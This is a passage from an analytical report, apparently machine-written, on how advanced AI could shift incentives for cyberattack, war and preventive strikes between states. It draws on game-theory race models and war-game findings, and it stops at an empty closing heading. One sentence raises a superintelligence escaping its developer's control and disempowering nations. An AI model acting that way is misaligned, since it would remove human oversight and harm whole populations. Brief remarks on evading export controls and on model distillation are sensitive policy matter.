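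In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, written for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) examined why states have rarely carried out cyberattacks that do broad and lasting damage to a country. He argued that states cannot predict the effects of their operations well, have to work within complicated secrecy rules, and have too few experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He thought the shortage of experts had mattered most and that AI agents would greatly reduce it.

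His argument and Slayton's are compatible. With more expert labour, a state could prepare operations against a hundred power stations instead of three, but it might still be unsure what would happen when it ran them. That uncertainty would matter to a government that wanted to disable a rival's cluster for six months. It matters less to a thief, who can check whether they have the file.

### If attackers adopt AI before defenders

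Suppose each side in the model of software flaws starts with 2 units of effort and AI eventually raises both to 8. The attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days both at the start and at the end, but the number in between depends on which side gets the AI tools first.

| Stage | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side uses AI | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Only the attacker uses it | 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
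| Only the defender uses it | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Both use it | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |

An attacker that adopts AI before the defender has sixteen times as many zero-days during the gap between their adoptions as one that adopts it second. The developer of a powerful model can influence which side adopts first. According to Epoch AI, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Such efforts help only if defenders act on the results before attackers have tools of similar quality.

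Finding a flaw is also only part of the defender's job. Someone has to write a repair, check that it does not break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and the defender needed 40 days to install the repair, so the system was exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 1 day and the defender's to 20, the system is exposed for 19 days, even though the defender has halved its delay. Old industrial equipment is often exposed for longer, because its owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the repair.

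A temporary advantage can have permanent results. Once a thief has copied a set of weights, better security next year will not get them back. An intruder can also leave hidden access for later use. Withers notes that US intelligence agencies have found that Chinese state hackers broke into American critical infrastructure to prepare for attacks in a crisis. Fixing the flaw that let the hackers in would not necessarily remove them.

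A state that expects defenders to catch up also has a reason to attack early, before it loses access. This motive is closer to prevention than to pre-emption. It is stronger for theft than for sabotage, because the rival can later repair a disabled cluster.

How long the gap would last is uncertain. Large technology companies have skilled security teams working around the clock and could adopt new tools within weeks. Small firms and local utilities cannot afford such teams and may stay exposed for years. A leading AI laboratory would presumably adopt the tools quickly, but it depends on power companies, equipment makers and contractors that may be slow to do so.

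### Armies, missiles and drones

James Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war, because advancing troops would be exposed to better surveillance and targeting while defenders could stay under cover. He also assumes that several states have similar AI, since a state that was far ahead might be able to blind or overwhelm its opponent.

Fearon also argues that doubt about one's own systems discourages attack. An attacker could not rehearse a whole invasion against a real enemy, just as it could not rehearse a disarming nuclear strike. AI adds to the uncertainty if commanders cannot predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, or suspect that the enemy has tampered with it. The defender faces the same problem but does not have to decide when to start a war. The argument is weaker if leaders trust their technology too much, as European governments did with their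 offensive plans before 1914.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a land invasion somewhat supports the view that plentiful AI-guided weapons would help the defender. Suppose a border has ten sectors, each with room for at most one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. If both sides have 2 units, the defender spreads them out, with 0.2 in each sector. The attacker puts a full unit into each of two sectors, loses 0.4 units in each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If both sides have 5 units, the defender has 0.5 in every sector, and even a full unit cannot break through. Cheap drones could let a defender fill the gaps in its line much sooner than soldiers could.

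Missiles are different, because the attacker does not have to pass through a line that the defender can fill. In the missile model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the target. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, and every surviving missile hits. If there are 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If there are 1,000, an average of 100 get through, even though the defender also has 100 times as many interceptors. The defender would need two interceptors per missile to reduce that to 10. AI that made both weapons cheaper to produce would therefore tend to help the attacker, unless it also made the interceptors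 more accurate.

Drones may fall between the two cases. Large attacking swarms could overwhelm today's defences, but defending drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, so enough of them might close off the airspace round a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this plausible but far from certain. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writers have assumed, without testing it, that new technologies make attack easier.

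### Biology

The main argument that biology favours the attacker is that defence takes longer. An attacker needs only one pathogen that infected people pass on to others. The defender has to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, then make it and deliver it to millions of people. If nothing slowed it, an outbreak that doubled every week would grow 128-fold in 7 weeks and about 16,000-fold in 14. AI might speed up detection and vaccine design, but it can do less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery.

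There is also evidence that AI helps people without expert training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. This shows that AI removes one obstacle for an attacker, but the result doesn't measure how much AI helps defenders, so it can't establish whether AI favours attackers overall.

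Even if attack is easier than defence, biological weapons are a poor way for one state to strike another's AI programme. A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and it would not damage the rival's chips or weights. The attacker's advantage matters more for terrorists and others who do not care whom they harm.

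## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme to stop it getting ahead?

A government that does not expect an attack this year may still have a motive for preventive attack, because it fears what its rival could do in five years' time. If it thinks the rival's next few training runs will make the rival much stronger, it may prefer to fight or sabotage the rival now.

### Promises that a rising state cannot make

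In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight when both would prefer a settlement. Part of his answer was the commitment problem. Suppose state Y is growing stronger relative to state X. Y would like to promise not to use its future strength against X, but no court can enforce that promise, and Y will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. Even if Y's current government is sincere, its next one might not be. X knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

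Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If Y grows slowly, it can make concessions along the way, and each small loss hurts X less than a war would. But if Y is about to leap ahead, it may be unable to offer enough beforehand to make up for what X stands to lose.

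### A two-period example

States X and Y are in dispute over something worth 1 in each of two periods. Y's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. A war lowers each state's payoff by c, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

If X attacks at once, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and holds the prize for both periods, so attacking is worth

2(1 − p1) − c

If X waits, the most that Y can offer it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period they bargain again, with Y now stronger. If they settle halfway between the worst terms that each would accept rather than fight, X gets 1 − p2. Waiting is therefore worth at most

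1 + (1 − p2)

Attack pays when p2 − 2p1 is greater than c.

| Y's chance of winning now | Y's chance later | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can be worth | When attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 − c | 1.1 | When war costs less than 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 − c | 1.4 | Never |

In the first row, if war takes 0.1 from each state, X can expect 1.3 from attacking, which leaves Y with 0.5. Both would do better under a deal that gave X the whole prize in the first period and 0.4 of it in the second, for totals of 1.4 for X and 0.6 for Y. But in the second period Y could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it would not settle for 0.6. X can foresee this, so it attacks, and both states end up worse off than under the deal.

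The example assumes that both states know the odds and the costs, that Y will certainly grow stronger unless X attacks, that Y will use its strength, and that one war settles the dispute for good. It also gives the two periods equal weight, which understates X's motive to attack if X expects Y's advantage to last. If the later period is three times as long as the first, even the smaller shift can make attacking worthwhile. Attacking is then worth 2.8 − c and waiting at most 2.2, so X gains by attacking whenever war costs less than 0.6.

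The assumption that one war settles the matter is probably the least realistic one for AI. In the earlier calculation, destroying a site with 70 per cent of Y's compute delayed Y by 8.4 months. If X would otherwise have spent ten years in a weaker position, the delay spares it about 7 per cent of that time. To achieve much more, X would need to overtake Y during those months or be willing to strike again.

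### Shifts in power that are hard to observe

Power often shifts because a government decides to invest in something, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include this decision in their model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If X can see the investment, the threat of attack should prevent it. In the first row of the table, with war still causing a loss of 0.1, Y expects 0.5 if its programme provokes a war. If Y stays at its present strength, it expects 0.3 in each period, or 0.6 in total. Y therefore does not start the programme, and X has nothing to attack.

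War becomes more likely when a state's investment in a weapons programme would greatly change the balance of power and is hard for its rival to observe. A state may then gamble on finishing a programme before its rival notices, or the rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Secrecy also prevents Y from compensating X in advance, since a sudden offer of the whole prize would reveal what Y was doing. If X doesn't attack and Y has a secret programme, X gets 0.7 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, or 0.8 in total. If X doesn't attack and Y has no such programme, X gets 0.7 twice, or 1.4. Attacking is worth 1.3 in both cases. X therefore does best to attack once it puts the chance of a secret programme above one in six, though at that threshold it would usually be attacking a rival that had none.

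AI development is only partly visible. Even if X can see all of Y's large data centres, a better training method could make Y much stronger without any new buildings. Deterrence may also work less well than in the model. A government that gives up a secret weapons programme loses only the weapons, whereas one that gives up large training clusters also loses the commercial benefits of AI.

### The variables in RAND's framework

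RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the various kinds of preventive action would work, what their downsides would be, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

The expected shift corresponds to the gap between p1 and p2. Its speed and duration matter as well as its size. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that had fallen behind would have time to catch up. The risk of an attack would be greater if AI could rapidly improve itself and its owner could put the results to military use almost at once.

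How well an attack works depends on what Y's programme needs and how easily Y can replace it. Karl Mueller lists data centres, models, chip factories, power supplies, researchers and even investors as possible targets. X might therefore find a weak point even if Y guarded its largest cluster well.

The main danger of an overt attack on a nuclear power is escalation. If X thinks a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as living with a dominant Y, a strike certain to prevent Y's dominance would be worthwhile only if the risk of it causing a nuclear war was below 10 per cent. If the strike had a one-in-four chance of success, that risk would have to be below 2.5 per cent.

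Burdette and Demelash's last variable, which covers excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as war, can matter as much as the military balance. Suppose that in the first row of the table X thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that Y would exploit its new strength, and otherwise expects to keep its present share of 0.7. X's expected share in the second period rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Waiting is then worth up to 1.4, and X never does better by attacking.

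According to the passage Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state's lead will last. Even so, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They conclude from three scenarios that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends the comparison from preventive war to preventive attacks.

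The state that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a forecast that might be wrong. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might be able to use it to attack more effectively and with fewer resources. But it might see less need to attack if it expected its lead to keep growing.

### Would the first state to reach AGI gain decisive power?

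Whether a state would attack depends on how much power AGI would give its owner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They propose MAIM in response to this danger.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains why a state might fear a rival's lead. Once a developer automates AI research, its AI can help build better AI, so a small lead may grow quickly. Large further gains are still possible in both chips and algorithms. The leading state could use its advantage to interfere with rival programmes, build up its industry and develop new weapons, until no other state could resist it. A rival would also have reason to worry about the leader losing control of its superintelligence, which might then disempower both countries.

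RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd include two versions of this danger among the five hard security problems they think AGI poses. The first state to reach AGI might suddenly gain a decisive "wonder weapon", or AGI might change the balance of power more generally, for instance through economic growth. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes wonder weapons as able to overwhelm intelligence systems, information ecosystems and cyber defences. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mitre gave the Senate Armed Services Committee the same warning. He presented it as a possibility to prepare for, saying only that AGI "might" have this effect.

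Fearon argues, in Kreps and colleagues, that a state with AGI could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only by destroying a rival's weapons before launch or intercepting them all afterwards. He thinks neither outcome is likely enough to justify a pre-emptive attack or an intensive arms race.

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If Y has 200 nuclear weapons and X has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, X can expect two to survive, and its chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. X could not test its plan in advance, so it would not know whether 99.9 per cent was right. A cyberattack on Y's command systems would probably disable them only for a time, so X would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow Y's government before Y recovered.

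Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less plausible. Attackers can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. A state that feared a perfect defence could also do without missiles, by smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or sending them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could each move missile submarines to a large lake of their own.

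Fearon makes a similar argument about economic growth. If Y used AGI to multiply its economy tenfold, threatening X's survival would still be very dangerous. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can usually win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher.

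Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, the only rational policy would be to destroy AGI research everywhere, and racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. Realistically, AI may design a brilliant weapon, but people still have to build factories, train troops and settle thousands of practical disputes before an army can use it, which gives a rival time to respond.

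His case is strong on conquest but weaker on lesser losses. He accepts that AGI might help a state take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector also have little reason to feel safe on the basis of his argument. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or most of its population, though he considers the idea fanciful.

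The case for preventive attack is weaker between the United States and China because both have secure nuclear forces. Each therefore has less to fear from the other's AGI, and would take an enormous risk by bombing the other's data centres. The remaining danger is that leaders may disagree with this reasoning and attack anyway.

### What leaders believe

Mueller, who gives more weight to leaders' beliefs than to the facts, thinks preventive attack might look very attractive to leaders who believed that falling behind in AI threatened their country's survival or its position as a leading power. In the two-period example, p2 is really X's estimate of Y's later chance of winning. If the true figure is 0.6 but X's advisers put it at 0.9, X may start a war it would not have wanted with better information.

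Wrong beliefs can also prevent an attack. Leaders who regard AGI as hype have no reason to risk a war over it, even if it is about to make their rival dominant. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Gradual progress may also discourage an attack, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last and no single release gives a rival a clear reason to attack.

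Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from RAND's work that people who convince politicians that AI will transform the world may also be making preventive attack more likely. But a government that knew nothing about AI could panic when a rival announced a breakthrough, and might have only a few days to learn what it meant. It would probably be safer to explain both AGI's possible power and its limits, including the obstacles to a disarming strike.

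Delaney gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would attack in some way that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a probability of about 42 per cent that China would both expect this loss and attack. The figures are his personal judgements, but they are much higher than one would expect from Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely.

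Part of the difference is that Delaney also counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, which need not lead to war. However, a single covert operation may delay a programme by only days, so a six-month delay would probably take many successful operations, or missile strikes, which Delaney considers less likely than cyberattacks. His second figure is therefore probably too high, unless AI makes sabotage much more effective.

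States might also attack AI sites for other reasons. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either great power could strike the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its rival. Iran and Ukraine struck data centres in wars that had not begun over AI. If American or Chinese missiles ever hit the other country's training clusters, it will probably be during a war that began over something else, when much of the harm from escalation has already been done.

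### Alternatives to attack

A state that fears falling behind can often reduce the gap without fighting. One way is to follow quickly, as Mueller thinks China's leaders might do. They might expect China to make better practical use of AGI than the Americans, or doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. If following quickly lowered Y's later chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.6, X would no longer have a reason to attack.

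Whether this works depends on how quickly the leader pulls away and how much compute each state has. A state with far fewer chips might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it would run fewer copies of them and could do less research with their help.

Espionage can narrow the gap too, and it can correct an exaggerated estimate of a rival's progress. State hackers probably still have the advantage over most AI developers, so theft may look much more attractive than a missile strike. But if Y protects its weights so well that X can neither copy them nor tell how capable they are, X loses one of its alternatives to attack. Theft is harmful enough that Y should still try to prevent it, but Y may need another way to reassure X.

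Bargaining would be the least harmful solution if the states could overcome the commitment problem. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. The US and Chinese governments already made one modest agreement in November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

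A promise by Y to behave well after it becomes dominant would be hard to trust, because nobody could then enforce it. Delaney considers whether the United States could write a rule into its models so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build an AI without the rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict rule, and China would also need a way to check that the models contained it.

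Agreements about capability are more promising than agreements about intentions. If Y accepted a limit that kept its later chance of winning at 0.6, X would be safe without trusting Y's goodwill. Y would also do better than by fighting now, since it would get 0.6 in the second period instead of an expected 0.5. But X would need a way to verify the limit. Otherwise Y could agree to the limit and secretly exceed it, which would bring back the problem that Debs and Monteiro described.

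A dominant Y might also choose to leave X alone. Delaney observes that even a state certain to win a confrontation could have economic reasons to avoid one, because it would divert resources from rapid growth and end profitable trade. X cannot rely on Y's restraint, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that a rival's AGI would inevitably lead to conflict.

### Evidence from war games

No government has had to decide whether to attack a rival that was close to AGI, so researchers have used games to study the choice. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players usually form four teams that represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that teams playing governments sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI when they think they are falling behind.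 The game's facilitators also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

Players sometimes attack in the game, but nobody can infer from this how often real governments would. The game is about a race towards advanced AI, and it aims partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so they spend it thinking about the circumstances in which an attack is most tempting. They also do not have to live with the consequences. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that war games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not share. They add that players' backgrounds, and even their mood on the day, can affect the results in ways that are hard to control.

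RAND's Breakwater game addresses preventive attack more directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to find out when competitors might use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. To test the hypotheses, researchers would need to run the game many times and change one condition at a time, for example by telling some teams that AGI was two years away and others that it was ten.

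Another RAND exercise gives some support to Mueller's view of beliefs. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. But an aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants who already favoured tough policies may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

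RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China moved from online influence campaigns to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. RAND wrote those attacks into the scenario, so they are not evidence that China would choose to make them. But the players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, and a government that expected its rival to have the same trouble would see less risk in sabotage.

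## How do racing and the spread of models change the incentive to strike?

X's motive for a preventive attack depends on how far ahead it expects Y to get, and for how long. Racing can widen or narrow a lead, while theft and open release usually narrow it. The state behind has less to fear from a narrow lead, but the leader then has less room to be careful. Most models of AI races are about this second effect.

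### Precautions and the size of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

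If there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More competitors and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A higher μ means more precautions, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Information had a surprising effect. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

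| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and teams that know they are closely matched are tempted to cut corners. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. If e falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that know nothing about capabilities drops from 60 to 20 per cent.

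The race model leaves out attacks by one team on another. If teams could attack each other, a large lead would make an accident less likely but a preventive attack more likely. When a trailing team gets a copy of the leader's AI model, the trailing team has less to fear, but the leader now has a rival close behind it and more reason to hurry.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

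Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The first number in each cell is X's payoff.

| | Y keeps to the baseline | Y accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps to the baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **X accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

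(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 16. If c were 25 instead of 10, neither country would want to break mutual restraint, because it would get 51 by accelerating alone and 60 if both held back. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, because a country that held back alone would get 19 instead of 35. Each country therefore needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

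Copying can also make restraint stable. If the country that comes second can copy the winner's model, and this raises B from 20 to 70, the left side falls from 16 to 6. That is less than the original c of 10, so neither country gains by accelerating alone.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C the interim payoff when both hold back, and F the interim payoff to a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

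((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

With the original numbers, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield at least 0.67 more per round than acceleration. At 50 per cent, restraint has to yield at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. A threat to accelerate if the other country does can help, but only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

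Without such threats, players may hold back only when the danger is very great. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players each commit to always being safe or always being unsafe. They can sustain mutual safety only if the maximum risk of disaster is at least about 52 per cent, and mutual recklessness remains stable until that risk reaches about 92 per cent. These thresholds depend on the size of the game's prizes.

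Armstrong and colleagues' result about information seems to count against openness, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. If the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that trust each other too little always race until disaster. Faster detection does not always help in that model, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait until it knows.

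Openness is therefore probably most useful when states can act on what they learn. If all they can do is learn that the race is close, openness may make them more reckless.

### Why racing developers neglect security

A close race discourages precautions, including the protection of model weights. If the strictest protection sets research back by 1.2 months a year, as in the earlier example, a developer six months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose its lead in five years, and one a month ahead would lose it in ten months.

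A developer's nearest competitor may well be another company in the same country. The developer could therefore leave its weights exposed to foreign spies to stay ahead of that rival, even though its government would much prefer both companies to be secure. If the government required the same protection from both, neither would lose ground to the other, but both would lose 1.2 months a year to any foreign developer that skipped it.

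Miles Brundage, in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that companies already cut corners. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did so. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of this change, but he thinks competition also contributed, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

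Weak security can in turn make the race worse, because a developer whose models keep leaking must keep producing better ones to stay ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft of weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify racing.

### Is a slow race or a fast one more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. Kreps expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their actions. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow, secretive one.

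Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of change itself. The superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutually assured destruction and set up channels of communication, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel it has to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, although a strike against a future capability is usually called preventive.

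Their forecasts also differ. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless governments or companies made a serious effort to prevent it.

Suppose a slow transition takes ten years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, or about 10 per cent in total. A two-year transition is safer only if its annual risk is below about 5 per cent. Kreps's conclusion therefore holds if making the transition five times as fast raises the annual risk less than fivefold.

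Among theories of preventive war, Powell's argument that rapid shifts in power cause war favours Brundage, while Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden investments favours Kreps. But Kreps's case for speed depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and visible data centres. A close race encourages secrecy, and she accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not. Brundage therefore seems to have the better argument about speed, and Kreps is right that secrecy makes speed more dangerous. A slower race with more openness would deal with both problems.

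### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of whether developers can stop racing. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. By August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the leading developers as "sort of paused", though they had no formal agreement.

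Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed or penalties for violations.

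Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not reduce what each laboratory gains by speeding up. His model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. The figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are much less reliable than the general point about incentives.

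Anthropic nevertheless slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model develops its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic was moving engineers to safety and security. It had also started training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. So a leading developer accepted a delay partly for security.

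Amodei wants legislation because he does not expect every company to slow down voluntarily. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article, he proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve the next one. OpenAI proposed a flexible ceiling on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Competition law is another obstacle because a joint slowdown might count as collusion. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. President Trump was sceptical of slowing down, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

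These events show that developers have some choice over the pace. But a six-week delay to one stage of training is small, and all these developers are American. The calls are weak evidence of what governments would do if they thought AGI would decide the balance of power. If the leader slowed down, a state that is behind would have less reason to attack, much as it would if it caught up.

### How models and chips spread

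A rival can catch up by copying as well as by doing its own research.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The model itself, perhaps before its release | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | Some abilities of a model it can question | Its own model, and chips to train and run it |
| Open-weight release | A published model | Chips to run it |
| Smuggled chips, or chips used abroad | The means to train and run models | A model, or researchers who can build one |

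To distil a model, the rival sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can do this through ordinary customer accounts, so it does not need to break in. The developer can close suspicious accounts, but it can't easily tell every rival from a legitimate customer. Distillation works only on models the rival can query, whereas a thief might copy a model the developer has kept for its own use.

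Governments can restrict chip exports, but rivals can smuggle chips or use chips located in another country. Brundage points out that one country may operate a data centre in another, which hides who controls the computing power. He cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report about Chinese AI companies that got round American restrictions by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both figures compare published models, so they may understate the advantage of a leader that has better unreleased models.

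A lag of a few months could also matter much more if AI speeds up research. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway from the first milestone to the last, and only 3 months to do the rest. A rival 3 months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. The size of a lead in months is therefore a poor guide to how much the state behind has to fear.

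### When the rival gets a copy

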